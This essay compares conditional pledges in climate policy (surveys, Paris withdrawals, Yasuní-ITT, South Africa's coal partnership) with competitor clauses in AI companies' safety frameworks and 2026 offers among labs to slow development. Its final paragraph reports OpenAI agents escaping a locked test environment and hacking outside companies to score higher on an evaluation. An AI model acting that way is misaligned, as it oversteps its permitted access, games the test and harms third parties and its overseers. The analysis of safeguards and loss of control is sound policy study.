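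But these answers also cast doubt on whether a government can credibly withhold an extra cut. In the American experiment, 55 percent of respondents gave the same answer in all five scenarios, and most of those wanted a large cut. If voters want the higher target in any case, a government gains little support at home by waiting for others.

Unlike the scenarios, which described what other countries did, an increase condition describes what a country might do. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested such conditions directly with more than 10,000 people in ten countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil. They told each person that countries needed to cut emissions by 30 percent on average by 2030, and asked what their own country should promise. Later each person read about a foreign pledge set relative to that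 answer. For somebody who had chosen 40 percent, the foreign pledge might be 30, 40 or 50 percent without conditions, or 30 or 40 percent plus another 10 percentage points if other countries agreed to the same. The researchers then asked again what the person's own country should promise.

People wanted a larger cut from their own country only when the foreign pledge was above their own figure and fully unconditional, and even then the increase was slight. An offer of 40 percent plus a conditional 10, which has the same form as the European pledge, did not raise the cut they wanted. When a foreign pledge added up to exactly a person's own figure, making the last ten points conditional lowered the cut that person wanted at home. People may have read the condition as a sign that the foreign government was not serious.

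Conditions did better with a government's own voters. When people chose between possible pledges by their own country, they preferred unconditional cuts up to about the 30 percent they had been told was necessary. Well above that level, making the last ten percentage points of the cut conditional raised support by around 5 percentage points. An increase condition may help a government win support at home for a high target even if it doesn't influence people abroad.

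The surveys do not all agree. Tvinnereim, Lachapelle and Borick (2016), in *Is Support for International Climate Action Conditional on Perceptions of Reciprocity?*, found little interest in reciprocity in Canada and the United States, but respondents in Norway and Sweden did care about it. Aklin and colleagues cite experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in which people wanted other countries to reciprocate, apparently out of fairness. Conditional pledges may be aimed at industries and officials, who follow negotiations much more closely than the public does. Public surveys would miss any effect on them.

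### After the United States left the Paris Agreement

In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The exit took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in early 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. Any government whose climate target depended on American effort now had a strong reason to lower it.

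Other countries mostly did not weaken their climate commitments when the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement. None followed it out the first time, and none had done so the second time by the end of 2025. In September 2020, weeks before the first American exit took effect and before the presidential election, Xi Jinping promised that China would become carbon neutral before 2060. That December the European Union raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 40 to at least 55 percent below 1990 levels, though by then Biden had won and promised to rejoin. Brazil did weaken its pledge. Its new plan of December 2020 kept the same percentage cut but applied it to a higher estimate of past emissions, which allowed it to emit more. President Bolsonaro had been hostile to climate policy since before he took office, so the American exit may have made this easier to justify but was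 hardly his main reason.

The pattern in 2025 was similar but weaker. China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. The European Union agreed on a range of 66.25 to 72.5 percent below 1990 levels for the same year, after months of argument among its members. Both went further than their earlier plans, but many analysts had hoped for considerably more from China.

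This evidence has limits. Under the Paris Agreement, each new plan is supposed to go beyond the last, so a government that wanted to retaliate would probably raise its target by less instead of lowering it. Nobody knows what China or Europe would have promised if the United States had stayed. A pledge also places little burden on a government until it acts. Aklin and colleagues cite research by Sam Rowan that found countries pledged more when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners merely pledged more. American climate policy might therefore affect other countries' targets even if American membership in the agreement does not.

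In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the main conflict over climate policy is within countries, between groups that would gain from it and groups that would lose, such as coal producers. On their account, governments adopt climate policy when its supporters are strong enough, and other countries' conduct matters much less. Australia fits this view well. A change of government stopped the move to a target above 5 percent in 2014, while other countries were increasing their efforts. After another change of government in 2022, Australia raised its 2030 target from 26–28 percent to 43 percent within weeks.

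The calm response to the American exits is evidence against the claim that fear of retaliation was sustaining the pledges. If governments had been playing tit-for-tat, some of them should have lowered their targets. The response does not refute the broader theory of free riding. A country in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would already be making little effort, so another country's exit would give it no reason to change. Free riders might have made low pledges in 2015 and kept them after 2017.

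Domestic politics explains the increases better, since a country that wanted to free ride had no need to promise more while the world's second-largest emitter was leaving. Groups in a domestic debate can still cite what other countries do. The Australian industry groups did so to oppose a higher target, though they would very likely have opposed one anyway.

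## Climate plans that depend on outside finance

In 2009, some rich countries offered higher targets on the condition that other countries cut emissions too. Most developing countries instead made their pledges conditional on receiving money or other support. A rich country could therefore meet Kenya's condition by paying for a wind farm there, even if its own emissions rose.

This makes the arrangement a purchase, which can fail because the temptation to free ride moves from the countries that cut emissions to the countries that pay for the cuts. Suppose it costs a country $9 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide that would do $50 of damage in total to 40 rich countries. Any price between $9 and $50 leaves both sides better off. But if the damage is spread evenly, each rich country gains only $1.25 from the avoided tonne, so none would buy it alone, and each can hope that the other 39 will.

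The threat to withhold emissions cuts if the money does not come is also weak. A government that carries it out adds to warming everywhere, including at home, and the donor that failed to pay bears only a small share of the harm. Resuming nuclear tests, by contrast, can hurt the rival that broke its word.

Either the donors or the government must also go first. Donors that pay in advance may lose their money if the government changes its mind, and a government that acts before it is paid may never receive the money.

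### What 168 plans asked for

Pauw, Castro and colleagues examined all 168 national climate plans of the time in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (2020). Their summary, Climate Policy's *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement*, reports that 136 of the plans, or 81 percent, depended on at least one kind of support, whether finance, technology or help in building skills and institutions. The conditions covered adaptation to a warmer climate as well as emissions cuts.

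Governments often defined these conditions poorly. If a government offers to do more "with adequate international support" without naming a sum, a donor cannot tell how much to pay or for what, and nobody can judge afterward whether the support was adequate.

The plans' costs were also far higher than the finance on offer. Rich countries had promised developing countries $100 billion a year from 2020. Pauw and colleagues calculated that even if all of that money went to carrying out the plans, which they thought unlikely, it would cover only about 23 percent of the cost of the partly conditional ones, which implies a total cost of roughly $435 billion a year.

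Outside support can make the Paris Agreement fairer, because countries that did little to cause climate change do not have to pay for the whole response. But plans that depend on this support may not be carried out. The Agreement gives priority to the least developed countries and small island states, and these countries were more likely than others to attach conditions to their plans. Existing aid was distributed differently from what countries requested, particularly for middle-income countries and for adaptation, so donors would have had to redirect their aid as well as increase it.

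Pauw and colleagues recommended that governments agree on which contributions may be conditional, and that countries asking for support supply credible cost estimates and investment plans. They wanted rich countries to help prepare those plans, direct climate finance explicitly toward them, and announce intended support in their own plans. The advice is sensible, but it requires a lot of paperwork from the governments with the fewest staff, and a ministry that spends a year costing its plan has no assurance that anyone will fund it.

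### How much of the promised cut depends on money

By the end of August 2026, governments had submitted 127 new plans on behalf of 154 parties, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). The European Union's single plan covers 28 of those parties. The UN climate secretariat calculated that the plans would cut global emissions to 6 percent below their 2019 level by 2035, or to 9 percent below if the parts conditional on outside support were also carried out. About a third of the promised cut therefore depends on that support. Even the larger cut is far short of the 37 percent needed to stay below 2°C, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026).

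The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) makes a separate estimate in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. A summary of the October 2026 edition, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts 2035 emissions under countries' climate plans at 11 to 15 percent below the 2025 level. The lower figure probably covers only the unconditional parts of the plans and the higher one the full plans, because the higher one fits UNEP's figures for conditional plans. If so, the conditional parts would cut emissions by about 2.3 billion tonnes a year. Even if countries carried them out, the world would emit 6 billion tonnes too much in 2035 to stay below 2°C. Without them, the excess would be more than 8 billion tonnes.

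UNEP's 2025 edition projected warming this century of up to 2.5°C under unconditional plans alone and up to 2.3°C with the conditional parts added. In the 2026 edition, the projection for countries' pledges rose to 2.6°C, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that UNEP's Anne Olhoff attributed the worse outlook to the American exit from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions of past emissions. Neither factor concerns whether poor countries received support.

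The conditional parts of the pledges matter, but they would lower projected warming by only about 0.2°C. One reason is that China, the United States and the European Union never made their targets depend on foreign money. Many of the countries with conditional targets emit little greenhouse gas. The money they receive probably matters more for building power plants and flood defenses than for limiting warming.

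By September 2025, only 13 countries, which together produce less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. Most conditional offers for 2030 therefore still came from earlier plans, and any prices in them were several years old.

### Promised money and delivered money

At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries set the goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, they provided and mobilized $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. They passed the goal two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022.

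In November 2024, at a conference in Baku, governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. The money may come from public or private sources. The governments also called on everyone to work toward $1.3 trillion a year, but did not make anyone responsible for providing it. At 2.5 percent inflation, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $230 billion bought in 2024.

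| Amount per year | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | Goal for 2020 |
| $115.9 billion | Finance in 2022, by the OECD's count |
| About $435 billion | Cost implied by Pauw and colleagues' estimate |
| $455–584 billion | Needs that developing countries had costed in their plans, as cited in the Baku decision |
| $300 billion | Goal for 2035 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the plans differ in what they cover and some of the finance goes to projects outside them, but no reasonable adjustment closes the gap. In Baku, governments acknowledged needs of at least $455 billion a year before 2030 and promised about two thirds of that annual amount by 2035.

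Global climate finance as a whole is much larger, averaging $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, The Straits Times reports, mostly because of private investment in clean technology and household spending on electric cars and heat pumps. Much of this spending, such as a family in Oslo buying a heat pump, does not help meet the terms of any conditional plan. Adaptation earns investors little, and international public finance for it in developing countries fell from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023, according to the newsletter CarbonCopy. The 2023 amount is about 7 percent of the $365 billion a year that national plans call for.

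Even the amount delivered depends on how one counts loans. About 69 percent of the public finance in the OECD's 2022 figure consisted of loans, counted at full value even though borrowers must repay them. Suppose a country borrows $100 million for 20 years at 2 percent interest, repays the principal at the end, and would otherwise have paid the market rate of 7 percent. The loan benefits the country as much as a gift of about $53 million. The same loan at 7 percent would save the country nothing but would still count as $100 million. Oxfam, a charity that campaigns for more aid, estimated the true value of the support in 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. A donor and a recipient can therefore disagree about whether the donor has paid, even when both have calculated correctly.

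### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave the oil under part of the Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, untouched in return for $3.6 billion over 13 years. His government put that at half of what the oil would earn. The offer was called Yasuní-ITT, after the three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini, which held about 846 million barrels, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves.

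Burning that oil would release about 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price came to less than $9 a tonne, or a little over $4 a barrel. That was cheap if the oil stayed in the ground permanently and nobody else pumped more to replace it.

The terms dealt fairly well with the problem of who goes first. In August 2010 Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund to spend the money on renewable energy, conservation and social projects. Donors would receive certificates that entitled them to a refund if Ecuador drilled. Correa disliked outside control. In January 2010 he had attacked an earlier draft as an affront to sovereignty, and his foreign minister then resigned.

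Ecuador received little of the money it had sought. Germany's parliament had supported the idea in 2008, but Dirk Niebel, who became development minister the next year, refused to contribute to the fund. One reason was his fear that other oil producers might also ask to be paid for restraint. On 15 August 2013 Correa ended the offer and said that the world had failed Ecuador. By his account, the fund had received $13.3 million, or 0.37 percent of the target, and donors had promised another $116 million for related purposes.

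Correa ended his promise not to drill, which its terms allowed because the payment had not arrived. But drilling had also become more attractive. He now valued the oil at about $18 billion, so the full $3.6 billion would have replaced only a fifth of the income instead of half. Ecuador was also borrowing heavily from China and repaying part of the debt in oil. Full payment might have kept him from drilling, but his government was short of money and would still have had a strong reason to drill.

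Pumping began in Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT oil fields in 2016. Campaigners had demanded a referendum since 2013, and after a long dispute over their signatures, the Constitutional Court allowed one. On 20 August 2023, about 59 percent of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground. By then the fields produced around 55,000 barrels a day, more than a tenth of national output. The government closed the first well a year later and said dismantling the rest would take more than five years.

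Ecuador's voters thus approved, without payment, much of what their government had tried to sell. The vote shows that a payment condition reflects what one government wants at one time. Neither Correa nor the donors could know what voters would accept ten years later. The money may still have been necessary in 2007, since seven years of drilling had changed both the fields and the politics by the time of the vote.

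### South Africa's coal

Donors designed the next large offers as packages for a whole energy system. In a *Just Energy Transition Partnership* (JETP), a group of rich governments offers a coal-reliant country loans, guarantees and grants to move away from coal faster, including help for miners and towns that would lose their income.

South Africa, which gets more than 80 percent of its electricity from coal, agreed to the first Just Energy Transition Partnership in November 2021. France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union offered it $8.5 billion over three to five years. Two months earlier, South Africa had lowered its 2030 emissions target from 398–614 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 350–420 million. Officials presented the outside finance as a way to reach the lower end of the new range.

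The partnership set no price per tonne and no payment for each plant closed, so it was more like a joint investment program than a sale like Ecuador's. Grants made up about 4 percent of the package. The rest was $5.3 billion in cheap loans, $1.5 billion in commercial loans and $1.3 billion in guarantees. South Africa's investment plan of November 2022 put the need at $98 billion over five years, more than eleven times the offer.

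Some of the money was agreed quickly. That same month France and Germany each agreed to lend 300 million euros, together about 7 percent of the original package. The state power company, Eskom, shut its old Komati plant in October 2022, but the country had power cuts almost every day in 2023, and Eskom later postponed the closure of three other plants to 2030. The European partners stayed in the agreement. Under a contract to pay for closures, they would have had to decide whether South Africa had broken it or had merely kept its electricity supply running.

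In March 2025 the United States withdrew from the partnership, as it did from similar ones with Indonesia and Vietnam. Other countries had joined or added money, raising the pledges to $13.8 billion, and the American exit reduced them to $12.8 billion. It removed about $1 billion in possible commercial investment and $56 million in grants, which ended projects that depended on the grants. South Africa's record on coal did not decide the withdrawal, which came when Washington was leaving the Paris Agreement and had quarreled with South Africa's government over other matters.

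The loss of about 8 percent of the pledges did not end the partnership or make South Africa abandon its targets. In its next climate plan, in 2025, the country set a range of 320 to 380 million tonnes for 2035. A package with several donors can continue after losing one, an advantage over a promise that lapses as soon as any party leaves. But the American share was small, which made this an easy test. If Germany and France left too, South Africa would lose the partners whose cheap loans had actually arrived.

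### Vague terms, padded requests and fairness

When a climate plan asks for unspecified support, the condition adds little to the promise because nobody can measure whether it has been met. The government can blame missing finance for any shortfall, and donors can point to some project they paid for. This is a drafting problem, and following Pauw and colleagues' advice on costs would solve much of it. A vague request can still be an honest first step, since a government may not know the cost until someone helps it find out. Even a precise request may not attract finance. Ecuador published a sum, a fund and a refund rule, and received almost nothing.

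The charge that countries request support for things they would do anyway is harder to answer. Any government that expects help has a reason to make its cheapest measures conditional on that help and to promise little without it. As solar power gets cheaper, more of these requests seem to be for projects that would be profitable without support.

A worthwhile project may not happen because poorer countries pay much more to borrow. A solar plant that costs $100 million and runs for 25 years needs about $11 million a year to repay its lenders at 10 percent interest, but only $7.1 million at 5 percent. If the electricity sells for $9 million a year, the plant is viable only at the lower rate. A cheap loan then gets a plant built that otherwise would not have been, even though the technology pays for itself. Donors can check whether a project needs such a loan by asking what private lenders would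 charge, whereas a government's intentions are harder to check.

That reply does not help with offers like Ecuador's, where the donor pays for something not to happen. The country has to convince donors that it will otherwise drill. Preparing to drill is the most convincing evidence, but it also makes the offer look like a threat. In 2014 the Guardian reported on documents suggesting that Ecuador had discussed access to the same fields with a Chinese bank in 2009, while it was asking for donations. Correa had always said that drilling was his second choice, so such talks would be consistent with the offer, but they would also give a cautious donor a good reason not to contribute.

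Defenders of payment conditions argue that without them, a poor country would unfairly have to spend money it needs for schools and hospitals on cutting emissions, to solve a problem that richer countries mostly caused. The premise is sound, and it is a strong reason for rich countries to pay, but a weaker reason for poor countries to refuse to act until the money comes. If it doesn't come, the condition protects the poor country's budget, but the country still gets the warming, and it may be left with old coal plants that cost more to run than their replacements.

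A plan can reduce that loss and still keep the country's claim to support. The government would carry out unconditionally whatever saves it money and attach a price to each remaining measure. Suppose those remaining measures would cut emissions by 20 million tonnes for $400 million. If donors pay $100 million, the country carries out the cheapest ones, cutting at least 5 million tonnes, instead of waiting for the whole sum. The form of the support also affects how fair it is. South Africa has to repay most of what its partners offered, with interest, so cheap loans can make its transition affordable but leave South Africans paying for most of it.

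## Clauses about competitors in AI companies' safety policies

The conditions in AI companies' safety frameworks are about competitors; the companies don't ask anyone else to pay for their precautions. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured their own risk partly against rivals' models. Five of the six added this comparison in 2025.

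### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors, but the company added one in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only "in that capability area". For example, if a rival's model lacked safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI could not use the clause to weaken its own protection against cyberattacks.

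OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

This is a lapse condition with a floor that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, and OpenAI judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, OpenAI could drop most of its own safeguards in that area and still be more protective than the rival. The clause also has no rule for restoring the old safeguards if the rival later improves.

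At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. By December 2026 the company had apparently not published the new version of the framework it was working on in August, so the 2025 clause still applied.

### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

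In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This was also a lapse condition, but it did not require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival. Otherwise, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

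Version 3.0 removed that general promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

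The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This lapse condition has an unusual trigger, because a rival can end Anthropic's restraint just by catching up, regardless of how careful that rival is.

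The commitment about careful competitors is an entry condition. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying its own work if necessary. The remaining commitment is an increase condition. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

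Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each three months from a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in this situation, which may be the usual one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart.

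Anthropic's policy also reverses the effect of uncertainty about rivals. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival's are weaker, so uncertainty favors restraint. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information, and in those cases it is free to continue.

Anthropic expects to carry out some plans regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its current protections against misuse for biological weapons. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. The policy resembles a climate plan with an unconditional part, but the company says it cannot commit alone to the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry.

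These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American regulators it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The company said it was still evaluating the implications, and it is unclear whether it considers any of the competitor commitments active.

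### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend" on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, an entry condition covering the whole policy. The company removed the sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower lapse condition, under which it may lower its recommended levels of security against model theft if the model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

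Meta's framework of February 2025 defines danger partly by comparison with other models. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If someone needs a model's help to build a weapon, and two companies have each released a model that could provide it, neither model is uniquely necessary. Each could therefore escape the "critical" rating because the other exists.

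Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including "open-weights models", which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model offers significant help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon do not need to loosen a safeguard when a rival releases a dangerous model, because the comparison with existing tools may keep the stricter rule from applying. This comparison works most like an entry condition, and it is harder for outsiders to notice than a lapse.

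### The clauses compared

The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from 2025, and the last two rows give the nuclear promises for comparison.

| Text | Kind | Trigger | Who judges | What may be loosened | Notice promised | Way back to the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Lapse | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards in that area, but not to the rival's level | Public acknowledgment | None stated |
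| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Lapse | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Required safeguards, with no floor | Acknowledgment of overall risk | None stated |
| Anthropic now, when in the lead | Lapse | Its significant lead ends | Anthropic | The delay | Regular risk reports only | Applies again if the lead returns |
| Anthropic now, when rivals are careful | Entry | Every relevant rival can make a strong safety argument | Anthropic | The delay never starts if one rival falls short | Regular risk reports only | Applies once the evidence exists |
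| Anthropic now, when a rival has a better safeguard | Increase | The safeguard costs Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | Anthropic | Nothing | Regular risk reports only | Not needed |
| Google DeepMind | Lapse | Similar public models have weaker security | Google DeepMind | Security levels | None stated | None stated |
| Meta | Close to entry | Another model could enable the same catastrophe | Meta | The "critical" rating | None stated | None stated |
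| Microsoft and Amazon | Close to entry | Existing tools offer similar help | Each company | The danger rating | None stated | None stated |
| Eisenhower's offer, August 1958 | Lapse for a year, then close to entry | A Soviet test; later, lack of progress on inspection and disarmament | The president | The whole suspension | None stated | None stated |
| American law, 1992 | Lapse | Any foreign nuclear test after September 1996 | Nobody named | The whole ban | None stated | None; Congress would have to pass a new law |

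OpenAI's clause is more careful than either nuclear text because it limits how far the company may loosen its safeguards and requires it to acknowledge the change publicly. But the clause's trigger is much harder to verify than a nuclear test, because OpenAI has to find out what a rival's model can do, how well the rival's safeguards work, and how the total risk would change if OpenAI loosened its own.

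Companies struggle to answer the first of these questions even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. In August 2026 it reported that progress in AI had sped up by less than the factor of 2 that its threshold specifies. The evaluation group METR saw the unredacted report and had far more information than a competitor would have had. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not.

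Mistakes of this kind could also undermine OpenAI's floor. Suppose two companies each promise to keep their safeguards just above the other's, but each underestimates the other's by 10 percent. Each can then loosen its safeguards to about 90 percent of the other's while sincerely believing that it is still the safer company. The level of safeguards keeps falling, as contributions did in the public goods experiments.

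### Why loosen safeguards because a rival has?

The case for these clauses is based on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, here the risk already posed by rivals' models. If a rival has released a model with the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards, and people whom the safer company turns away can use that model instead, the safer company's extra safeguards prevent little harm. They still take time and money, so the company may reasonably loosen them.

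How much a company's safeguards achieve depends mostly on whether the people they stop would switch to a rival's model. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a company's model, its safeguards stop 90 of them, and a rival's model has no safeguards. If all 90 switch to the rival's model and succeed, the safeguards prevent nothing. If 30 of them do not know that the rival's model could help, or cannot get it to run, the safeguards prevent 30 attacks.

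The effect of loosening safeguards also depends on whether the rival has none or only weaker ones. Suppose 100 people attempt misuse, the first company stops 90 of them, and all 90 then try the rival, which stops half. In total, 55 people succeed, 10 with the first company's model and 45 with the rival's. If the first company loosens its safeguards until they also stop only half, the total rises to 75. This assumes that the two companies' safeguards fail independently. If the loosened safeguards stopped exactly the same people as the rival's, loosening them would not change the total.

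The main objection to these clauses is that many risks add up across companies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it first appeared, and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* later set out the problem in detail. Harmful health advice, for instance, reaches more people if more companies are careless. An attacker may combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

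The objection is especially strong for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. If each unsafe model independently has a 1 percent chance of causing it, ten of them together have a chance of about 9.6 percent. An eleventh raises that to about 10.5 percent, so the company that releases it adds almost as much risk as the first company did.

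OpenAI's clause partly addresses this objection by barring the company from loosening its safeguards if doing so would meaningfully increase overall risk. Applied honestly, this limit should rule out most changes that make loss of control more likely. But the clause does not define "meaningfully", and small increases can accumulate. If companies make ten decisions in a row that each raise total risk by 5 percent, total risk rises by 63 percent, even though each company can call its own step small.

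A fixed baseline would make that accumulation visible. In its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of such a baseline. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a high absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from others. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report.

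Anthropic also makes an argument that does not depend on attackers switching models. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a good reason not to fall far behind, but it supports loosening safeguards only if the company remains safer than the rivals it is trying to keep up with. The world gains less from the company keeping up as its practices become more like theirs.

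The marginal risk argument is therefore most convincing as a reason for weaker protection against theft when anyone can already download an equally capable model. It is least convincing for loss of control, which is one of the main dangers of the highly capable models covered by Anthropic's promises to delay.

### Invoking a clause and rewriting a policy

No company appears to have announced that it was loosening a safeguard under one of these clauses. The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not done so, because it promised to acknowledge such a change publicly. It is weaker evidence for Google DeepMind, which did not promise notice in its clause, and almost no evidence for Meta, which could decide that a model is not uniquely dangerous without invoking any clause.

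Companies have instead changed their conditions by rewriting their policies. OpenAI added its clause that way, and Google DeepMind removed its broadest one. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy containing its 2024 exception rather than using the exception to lower a particular safeguard. The change was a precaution, since Anthropic wrote as late as July that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

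*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the new version, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The post also criticizes the company for letting people think it had committed to pause alone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old text plainly read as unconditional, which made the change "massive". The post is right that Anthropic could change the policy, but a rival or government trying to predict the company's behavior had good reason to rely on the stated conditions, and Anthropic removed its general promise without claiming that any of them had been met.

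Rewriting a policy is also easier than invoking OpenAI's clause. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect, without having to show that a competitor has done anything. OpenAI could likewise delete the four steps instead of following them.

The same freedom lets a company be stricter than its written policy requires. Both companies based the delays they announced in 2026 on their own safety standards.

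## Offers between AI companies to slow development, and how rivals answered

In 2026 AI companies went beyond the clauses in their own policies and began making public offers to one another. Their main worry was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors and may advance faster than people can supervise them. Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits for all leading developers, and each held back some of its own work without waiting for a rival to do the same.

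### An offer in June and a petition in July

Anthropic made the first offer in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June. The company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner".

This is a demanding entry condition. Someone must first build systems that can verify a slowdown worldwide, and then developers in several countries must all slow down. Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the offer, and the word "expect" commits it to less than a promise would.

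*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, repeats its author's earlier description of the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The risk is real, because even if five other developers were each 80 percent likely to slow down, independently of one another, the chance that all five would do so is only 33 percent. But if several companies made the same offer, a single agreement could meet all their conditions at once, as with the interlocking climate targets. In both cases, nobody had the job of arranging such an agreement.

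Anthropic also explained why it would not pause alone. One company could do so immediately, but this would mostly change who was in front. It thought the temptation to cheat on a joint pause would be "enormous", because a company that secretly kept going could take the lead. That temptation fits a prisoner's dilemma, but Anthropic also expected to join a verified pause, which fits an assurance game.

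On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreement among the signers.

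OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on a count of signatures by company: 546 from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Meta's chief scientist also signed, but Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all companies slow down, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game, and neither the petition nor the endorsements show which game the companies are in.

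### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

A week before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

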